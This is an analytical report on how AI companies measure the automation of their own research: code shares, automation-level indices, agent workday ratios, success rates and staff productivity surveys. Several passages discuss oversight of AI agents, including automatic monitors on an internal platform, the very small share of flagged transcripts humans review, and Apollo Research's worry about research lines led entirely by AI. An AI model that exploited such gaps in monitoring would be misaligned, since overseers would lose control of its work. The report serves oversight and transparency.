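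Microsoft's figure came from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, in a conversation with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Nadella qualified it with "maybe", and "written by software" could include the output of ordinary code generators. Zuckerberg had no number for Meta but predicted that AI might do half of the company's development within a year. For OpenAI, the best-known claims concern individuals. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at both companies had stopped writing code themselves, among them Cherny, who had not written any for more than two months. Enthusiasts who build coding tools are a poor sample of a company's staff, so we can learn from these claims what is possible for one person, but little about the average employee.

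### The dispute over Anthropic's 90%

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". Soon afterwards, he told the businessman Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

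*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim in about October 2025, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AIs wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but that the average for the whole company was more like 50%. If the count included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

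The claim could therefore be roughly right for some teams, or for the whole company on a loose definition, but wrong for the whole company on the definition most people would assume. Redwood concluded that the prediction had failed, and faulted Amodei for not clearly correcting the record. It also noted that he had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was progressing quickly. This is evidence that he gave a misleading impression, but it doesn't show that he meant to. Redwood thought he probably had only a vague sense of the share, and it would be odd for him to volunteer his clarification to Benioff if he were trying to deceive people.

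Redwood's definition shows how many cases a careful definition has to cover. It includes code from the kind of work that Anthropic's employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what goes into the relevant repositories. It excludes code that models write during training, code better described as training data, and probably one-off scripts. But an agent's work on a training environment counts if an employee might plausibly have done it. Two careful people could classify the same environment differently, and because AI can make thousands of these environments, their choices could change the measured share a lot.

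### Why a share near 100% stops being informative

A developer can raise its AI share without giving AI any work that people used to do. Suppose people keep writing 15,000 lines a month while AI's output grows from 85,000 lines to 285,000. The share rises from 85% to 95%. If AI's output then doubles to 570,000 lines, the share rises only to about 97%, even though this increase adds more lines than the first.

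Small disputes about definitions also matter more when the AI-written share is high. A dispute over 3% of the lines makes little difference when the share is 50%, but at 95% those lines could account for most of the remaining human work. A rise from 95% to 98% might mean that engineers have nearly stopped writing code, or that someone has reclassified a few configuration files.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that code shares have either reached this point or soon will, and that any ratio of AI to human work will tend to be inflated from now on. Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, in which about 10,000 agents generated 130 billion tokens (small pieces of text) in 88 hours. Most of those tokens were presumably not merged code, but next to that much output, almost any human contribution rounds to zero, even if a person chose the problem.

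Reporting the number of AI lines per human line avoids the 100% ceiling, because a rise from 80% to 90% becomes a rise from four to nine. But like OpenAI's workday ratio, this number has no upper limit. A developer whose share is above 90% would do better to report which work its people still do by hand.

### What a code share leaves out about research

The same share of AI-written code can correspond to very different speedups. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. A commenter objected that good companies review what they merge, and said he would be surprised if productivity rose less than about fourfold. They disagree about how much the extra code is worth, since code can pass review even if nobody would have paid a person to write it.

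Anthropic has since described work of this kind. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful and raised Claude's share of the code, but Anthropic lists them among work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so they didn't save anyone four years of work.

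The share can also miss valuable work that produces almost no code. In another of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one at a time and found the single debugging flag responsible in about two hours instead of two or three days. Turning off a flag may take one line, and a developer that counts lines would count it the same as a line in a script for plotting a graph.

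AI can write all of the code while people still handle the other stages of research that Chan and colleagues list, such as choosing ideas. In one Anthropic safety project that came close to this, agents proposed and ran their own experiments on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A code share near 100% would have been accurate for that project, but it wouldn't have shown what the agents achieved, what people contributed, or how well the result transferred.

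Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on real research sessions, and the results depended on which moments the company picked. When a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude model. When the researcher had already made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code when the company published both numbers, so a model can write most of a company's code and still have weak research judgement.

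### What to disclose with a code share

Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its share in a formal document, such as the technical report that accompanies a new model, and to explain exactly how it measured the share. Companies check such documents more carefully than an interview answer. A useful disclosure would include:

1. The unit, with the actual counts for both parts of the fraction as well as the percentage.
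2. The stage at which the developer counts code, and the dates covered.
3. Separate counts for unedited agent code, drafts that people edited, autocomplete and typed code.
4. Separate counts for generated files, tests and one-off scripts, including any that the developer leaves out.
5. The repositories included and excluded, with research and training code reported separately from products.
6. How the developer attributes code to AI, and how much it cannot attribute to anyone.
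7. The share of pull requests that agents made alone, as a check on the line count.
8. The percentage of AI-written and other lines still present after 30 days.
9. Any change of definition since the last report, with the previous figure recalculated on the new basis.

The third, fourth and fifth items matter most because they let a reader calculate a strict share and a broad share without relying on the developer's preferred headline figure. Most of the counts can come from a company's existing repository records. Separating agent drafts from later edits may need extra logs, which a developer can't reconstruct for past months.

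The core of an adequate disclosure for the invented month would fit in a few sentences: "In October our teams merged 100,000 lines into all our repositories, excluding generated files and one-off scripts. Agents wrote 60% of those lines without human edits and drafted another 15% that people then edited. Autocomplete supplied 10%, and people typed the remaining 15%. In the code that trains our models, agents wrote 40% without human edits. Agents alone made 120 of the 400 pull requests."

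## Checking how automation levels were assigned and what was left out

Automation levels cover work that a code share misses, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, but they depend more on judgement. A repository records every merged line, but no log records how independently an AI did a piece of research, so someone has to read about the work and rate it. Anthropic's figure of 26% is based on such ratings. To judge that figure, we need to know who rated the work, how the company combined the ratings, and which work it left out.

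### Epoch AI's scale and task list

Anthropic took its scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI modelled its proposal on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Economists use O\*NET to estimate how AI might affect the economy, but its tasks are too broad for tracking AI research. One task for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything they do.

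Epoch listed more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Its researchers then rated each task by how far they thought current AI automated it.

| Level | Label | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
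| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
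| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch describes the ratings as "quite subjective" and the list as a first attempt. It invites others to find better ways to rate the tasks, such as using internal benchmarks.

### How Anthropic built its index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The company built it roughly as follows:

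1. It adopted Epoch's levels and applied them to different R&D tasks.
2. It collected internal records of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* mentions Slack messages and other documentation.
3. It used its own Claude models to rate how independently AI had done the work.
4. It turned the ratings into the share of AI R&D work at each level.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It also reported that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64% was at exactly AL3, where people still make the decisions, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below.

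According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. It also expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, and plans to have independent evaluators monitor them.

None of this shows how often Claude's ratings were right. Neither Mint, Business Today nor Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a comparison with human raters. Anthropic did check an AI rater in a separate study of how people use Claude Code. It had a model read and classify each session, then compared the labels with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. That check was possible because logs record code changes, but no log records whether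 Claude "led" or "collaborated". Logs could still help test Claude's ratings, because if the ratings are meaningful, people should have stepped in less often in the work that Claude rated AL4 than in the work it rated AL3.

### How much the ratings could move

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down. The agent tests several explanations, finds the fault and fixes it, but the researcher interrupts twice to rule out a bad idea. The task is at AL3 if the interruptions count as making the decisions, and at AL4 if they count as correcting the agent. Cases like this are probably common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks done by agents inside OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours.

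Anthropic's headline figure depends heavily on where raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4, because so much of its work is rated AL3. A more generous rater who moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4 would raise the figure from 26% to about 32%, while a stricter rater who moved a quarter of the AL4 work down would lower it to 19.5%.

A threshold can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose 25 of 100 equally weighted tasks move from 3.4 in February to 3.6 in August on a scale with decimals. Rounded to whole levels, they go from AL3 to AL4. The share of tasks that AI leads jumps from zero to 25%, while the average level across all 100 tasks rises by only 0.05. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% may reflect a much larger change than this, but the two percentages alone don't show whether it does. The share of tasks at every level in each month would be more informative.

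The finding of "none at AL5" also depends on how AL5 is defined. Epoch's AL5 allows "little or no" human involvement in a task. As Mint describes Anthropic's version, an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. An agent that watches a training run overnight and restarts it after a crash might reach AL5 under Epoch's wording but not under Mint's. The finding is therefore more reassuring about whole projects than about single tasks.

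Using Claude as the rater adds two problems. Claude may give Claude's work too much credit, especially if the records include agents' own summaries of that work. The company may also switch to a newer model between editions of the index, so part of any rise could come from the change of rater. To rule this out, the company could have the new model re-rate the earlier months. There is no evidence that Claude's ratings were biased in either direction.

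Agents log nearly everything they do, but people can leave work unrecorded, as when two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a project. If AI leads 26 of 100 recorded tasks, and people handled another 20 that weren't recorded, AI's true share is 26 of 120, or about 22%. Missing agent logs would instead make the measured share too low.

### The task list and the weights

Even if every rating is correct, the automation percentage depends on how finely the list divides the work. If a list has ten equally weighted tasks and AI leads four, the figure is 40%. If the developer splits one of those four into three equally weighted tasks, AI leads six out of twelve, or 50%. Epoch split tasks where it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times, and it split tasks that call for research "taste" more finely because people disagree about them. These rules make sense for seeing where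 automation is happening, but they weren't designed to make every task equally important.

Epoch's list omits some decisions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it covers which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. The list could also go out of date. Epoch notes that AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos, and that they might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

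The weights given to research activities can matter more than which activities are listed. If AI leads 50% of a developer's coding tasks, 20% of its experiments and none of its decisions about what to research, the weighted average could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on the weights.

| Weights for coding / experiments / direction-setting | Calculation | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|---|
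| 70 / 20 / 10 | 35 + 4 + 0 | 39% |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | 15 + 8 + 0 | 23% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 10 + 6 + 0 | 16% |

The developer could defend any of these. The top row might reflect how many tasks there are of each type, and the bottom row how much each one influences the next model. A developer that wanted to impress investors could publish 39%, and one that faced a trigger at 20% could publish 16%, without changing any ratings.

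Weights that sound objective also have biases. If a developer weights activities by the hours people spend on them, the work that AI leads counts for little, because people now spend little time on it. If it weights them by the tokens agents produce, direction-setting gets almost no weight. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch's categories and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Weighting by the hours people would have needed without AI avoids both problems, but it gives full credit for work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

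Weights based on the volume of work also change over time. If agents start producing far more code, a developer could move from the middle row of the table to the top row, and its index would rise from 23% to 39% even though AI doesn't lead a larger share of any activity. Publishing a second version of the index with last year's weights would reveal this.

One of the first things to ask about Anthropic's index is how the company weighted its tasks, which the press accounts don't explain. A developer can limit the problem by publishing the share for each activity. In the example, a reader who has all three shares can quickly apply different weights, and no set of weights can give a total above 50%.

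### Platforms, models and sample weeks

Anthropic's post has several limits of a kind that a developer could use for selective scoping. Anthropic disclosed them, and nothing shows that it chose them for their effect on the figures, but each could change what a reader concludes.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's "most-used internal platform". Anthropic says all of their actions passed through an automatic monitor before execution. If a second platform ran a tenth of the company's agents without a monitor, coverage across the company would be 90%, and the published 100% would still be true. The statement that Claude isn't fully autonomous is similarly limited because it covers "any measured subset" of the work.

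The choice of base can change a figure even more. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or 0.05%. Pistillo and colleagues worked out that the platform must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review at most about 0.0001% of all transcripts, a share 500 to 1,000 times smaller.

During a sample week from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. If AI-driven work used 30 of every 100 units of R&D computing, safety would get 3.6 of those 30 units and 2.4 of the other 70, or about 3.4%. A developer that wanted to look careful would quote only the 12%. Anthropic published both percentages, called them conservative, and warned that some safety research takes a lot of people's time but little computing.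 METR's assessment was originally going to verify how much computing went to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, this check was dropped from its scope midway.

One week may also be unrepresentative of a year. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model Astra because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Research would therefore appear to have slowed dramatically in a report that covered only Astra for that week, even though total computing across all models barely changed.

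Whether a developer counts unreleased models also affects how fast its progress appears. thezvi thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the reading that its progress jumped once, when its model Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept its old pace. He argues that one could make a case for that reading from public models alone. A figure based on public models can lag months behind the research, and the developer partly controls the length of the lag because it decides when to release a model.

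### OpenAI's "research intern" and its agent workdays

OpenAI has tracked its progress partly against a goal it set itself in autumn 2025, which was to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. By OpenAI's definition, an intern does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal according to its own metrics.

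The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and a task of a few days is several times longer. The September claim could still be true, because an intern may ask for help. On Epoch's scale, "under human direction" sounds closest to AL3. By Anthropic's own ratings, more than 90% of its work had already reached that level. The two companies may have described similar situations, even though their announcements sounded very different.

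OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains this as 24.8 hours of agents running, including any subagents they launched, for every eight hours of human work. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much as one that spends eight hours on a successful one. OpenAI has repeated the figure in an essay about its business, near a passage on how customers can spend more, where readers could easily mistake it for a measure of output.

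Even the denominator of the 5.7 figure in OpenAI's November report is uncertain. Pistillo and colleagues give the figure per workday of human labour, while Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day. The increase since August would then be about 2.6-fold instead of 1.8-fold.

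### What OpenAI's success rates measure

The success rates are more useful because they concern results. In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that agents' estimated success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

These averages hide wide differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of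 two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Using its figures, if half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, the average success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to about 68% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, and the average would then understate the agents' progress.

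OpenAI reported in September that an AI classifier had also judged whether each task succeeded, and that the results excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 40 and leave 20 unclear, the success rate is 50% when the unclear tasks are excluded and 40% when they are counted as failures. Open-ended research seems more likely than routine work to end without a clear verdict, so the exclusion may tilt the results towards easier tasks.

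OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, as anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A company that counted only the people who design experiments might get quite different numbers. OpenAI's usage figures cover "most, but not all" of the agents' activity.

Despite these problems, OpenAI's breakdown lets outsiders reach conclusions that the company didn't advertise. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that agents are improving at real research tasks much more slowly than well-known forecasts predicted. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because, he says, the company has not released any with the same detail and quality. Even readers who reject his conclusion can prefer data that outsiders can analyze in this way.

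OpenAI's report also includes some evidence on direction-setting, which usage statistics barely capture. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. A few interviews aren't enough to establish a trend, but a single company-wide percentage would have hidden this difference between teams.

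### Research lines that AI leads from start to finish

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research object that an overall share can hide a more serious problem than differences between weak and strong teams. People may stay involved in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. That line could then produce improvements more or less automatically, with the risks that brings.

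Suppose a company has 20 lines of research, each with the same five tasks: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and analysing the result. If AI leads 25 of the 100 tasks, the company would report 25% however those tasks are distributed. AI might lead no more than two tasks in any line, with people doing much of the work in every line, or it might lead all five tasks in five lines and none in the other fifteen.

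Apollo proposes reporting automation levels for each category of task, using a standard list, and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is essential because a table of results by category could look identical for both versions of the company. In the second version, AI leads five of the 20 tasks in each category, or 25%, and the scattered tasks in the first version could easily divide in the same way. Only the flag would then show a regulator that AI was leading five lines of research from start to finish.

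Developers can also avoid the flag because they decide where one line of research ends and the next begins. A developer could merge a line that AI leads throughout with a neighbouring project in which a person still picks the questions, and the combined line would not be flagged. Defining a line by something the developer already records, such as a project with its own computing budget, would make this harder.

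## Checking staff surveys and speed-up estimates

Code shares and automation levels describe who did the work. Uplift also depends on what the same person would have produced without AI, which nobody observed and staff can only estimate.

### How the question changes the answer

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. One question asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three others asked about the value of their work, for example how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 for value. Answers differed noticeably even between two value questions that were meant to be roughly equivalent.

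Gains in speed and value differ because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. A separate note by METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. AI cuts the pull request to one hour. The engineer wants a balanced mix of both, so value is the square root of the product of the two counts. In an eight-hour day, the engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests, and now produces 4 of each.

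| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: time for the old day's work without AI, divided by time with AI | 8 / 4.8 | 1.67 |
| Value: value of the new day's work, divided by value of the old day's | √16 / √3.2 | 2.24 |
| New tasks: time for the new day's work without AI, divided by time with AI | 24 / 8 | 3 |

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive this ordering from a model in which people divide their time to get the most value. The ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them. The gap between the increase in value and the speedup on new tasks is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon on a dashboard that would have taken a month by hand, and honestly report a very large speedup on something the project barely needed.

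In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more output they produced with its model Mythos Preview than without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about its definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the company meant by productivity uplift and how far it endorsed the number. On one straightforward reading, the figure means that Anthropic would be as well off if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, which is a much stronger claim than "coding feels four times faster".

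An uplift estimate also depends on the baseline. If people are 3 times as productive with last year's model as with no AI, and 3.6 times as productive with the new one, the new model's uplift is 3.6 compared with no AI, or 1.2 compared with last year's model.

### Who answers, and which average

Anthropic's staff estimated productivity increases of 30% to 700% from Claude Opus 4.6, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). The company could therefore have said that the model made people 2.5 times as productive, using the mean, or twice as productive, using the median. Only 16 people answered, so one person can move the mean a lot. Removing the highest answer would lower it from about 2.5 times to about 2.2 times.

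Neither the arithmetic mean nor the geometric mean is always the right way to average speed-up estimates. Suppose two people used to produce the same amount, and AI makes one of them nine times as productive and does nothing for the other. Their combined output is then five times as high, which matches the arithmetic mean. But if the person who reported the ninefold gain was exaggerating, most of the exaggeration carries over into that mean. METR suggests that a geometric mean, which is 3 here, may suit cases where people's errors are proportional to their answers.

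The choice of respondents can matter even more. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 researchers are heavy users with an uplift of 4, and the other 80 have an uplift of 1.5. The mean for all staff is 2 and the median is 1.5. The developer could put the heavy users' figure of 4 in a recruiting pitch and the median of 1.5 in a safety document. The later estimate of 12 from informal Slack polls at Anthropic is hard to interpret partly for this reason.

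METR's own survey has a similar weakness. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR's employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR tentatively thinks this is because they knew about its earlier research on people overestimating how much AI helps, although they may also have overcorrected or done different work from the other groups.

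METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others and had too little information on another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR advises AI companies to ask about employees' gains from managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the employees.

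### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

Companies can also use a survey to support a low figure. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met this threshold.

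METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this evidence. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance of automating an entry-level researcher's job, which is not very low, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

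METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 staff members at random and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, based on a standard 95% confidence limit.

The survey's framing may also have encouraged low answers. Its title included ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and its opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but recommended more neutral wording.

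Five of the 16 staff surveyed had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Still, following up only on the alarming answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and underestimated the model, the follow-up would have missed it.

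One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR therefore objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

METR also found a gap in the argument itself. AI could speed up research dramatically before fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering and analysis while people choose the direction. A survey about full replacement could miss this speed-up.

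METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It still agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a rebuttal. The closest thing to a reply is an updated version of the review, in which METR says it expected the company to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest", which had been left out of the description of the software improvements. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but did not use it.

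### What happened when METR measured the speedup

METR's distrust of self-reports comes largely from an experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

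The measured slowdown is now dated. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what was measured is still a reason to doubt surveys, but people with more experience of AI may judge its effects better.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning group 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new group, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates.

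Programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes a milder version of this behaviour, holding back important or daunting tasks.

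Agents also made time harder to measure. If a programmer starts an agent on one task and spends the next hour on another, it isn't clear how long the first task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that programmers had expected to go much faster with AI, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. These estimates are far below the multiples people report in surveys, but no reanalysis can recover the tasks programmers withheld.

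Records of agents' work have the opposite bias. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate that seven of its technical staff saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimate leaves out everything they did without Claude Code and includes Cadillac tasks, so METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on true uplift.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or none. A developer could run such trials on its own staff, though it would have to accept slower work from the people without AI.

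### Why a tenfold speedup can leave the company less than twice as fast

By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a developer's research time and AI makes it ten times faster, research overall goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast. The developer can truthfully tell recruits that its researchers code ten times faster while telling a regulator that AI has not doubled the speed of research.

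"Coding is half the work" could mean half of researchers' time before or after they started using AI. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, examines how this choice changes the answer. If AI makes coding ten times faster and coding takes up half of an eight-hour day now, those four hours of coding would once have taken 40. The whole day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI, so the uplift is 5.5. This is the uplift on new tasks, while the 1.8 figure, which uses the time share before AI, is the uplift on old tasks. The square-root formula in METR's example would put the gain in value at about 3.2.

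The speedup for the whole company is lower again than the speedup for its researchers, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the overall speedup is the labour speedup raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing raised to the power 0.45. With computing unchanged, researchers who work 1.8 times as fast make the company's research only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponents are estimates, but any formula that gives computing a large role will produce a similar gap. Other steps can also become bottlenecks, as Anthropic says human code review did when its staff produced more code.

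### Kwa's estimate from the eightfold rise in code

Kwa started with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to estimate uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. In this formula, research output equals code raised to the power β, multiplied by other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If other work stays constant, uplift is 8 to the power β. With β at one half, uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

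Kwa found that the estimated uplift hardly depends on how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require coding to be about 23 times faster, which frees enough time to give an uplift of 2.75. If code substitutes easily for other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so an hourly speedup of about 4.8 is enough to explain the eightfold rise and gives an uplift of 2.91. The differences in coding speed and time spent coding almost cancel out because the increase in code happens to be close to eightfold.

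The uplift estimate depends much more on β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be about 1.9 with a β of 0.3 and about 4.3 with a β of 0.7. It falls below 2 if researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary β, and Anthropic could presumably supply better data on it.

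Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before may not hold. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, his estimate of uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in lines of code to 4.4-fold, and uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is likely, partly because his calculations leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding. His central estimate is about 2.5.

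His colleague Nate Rush finds it plausible that uplift has passed 2, but objects to inferring so much from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush also has more doubts about which employees the average covers.

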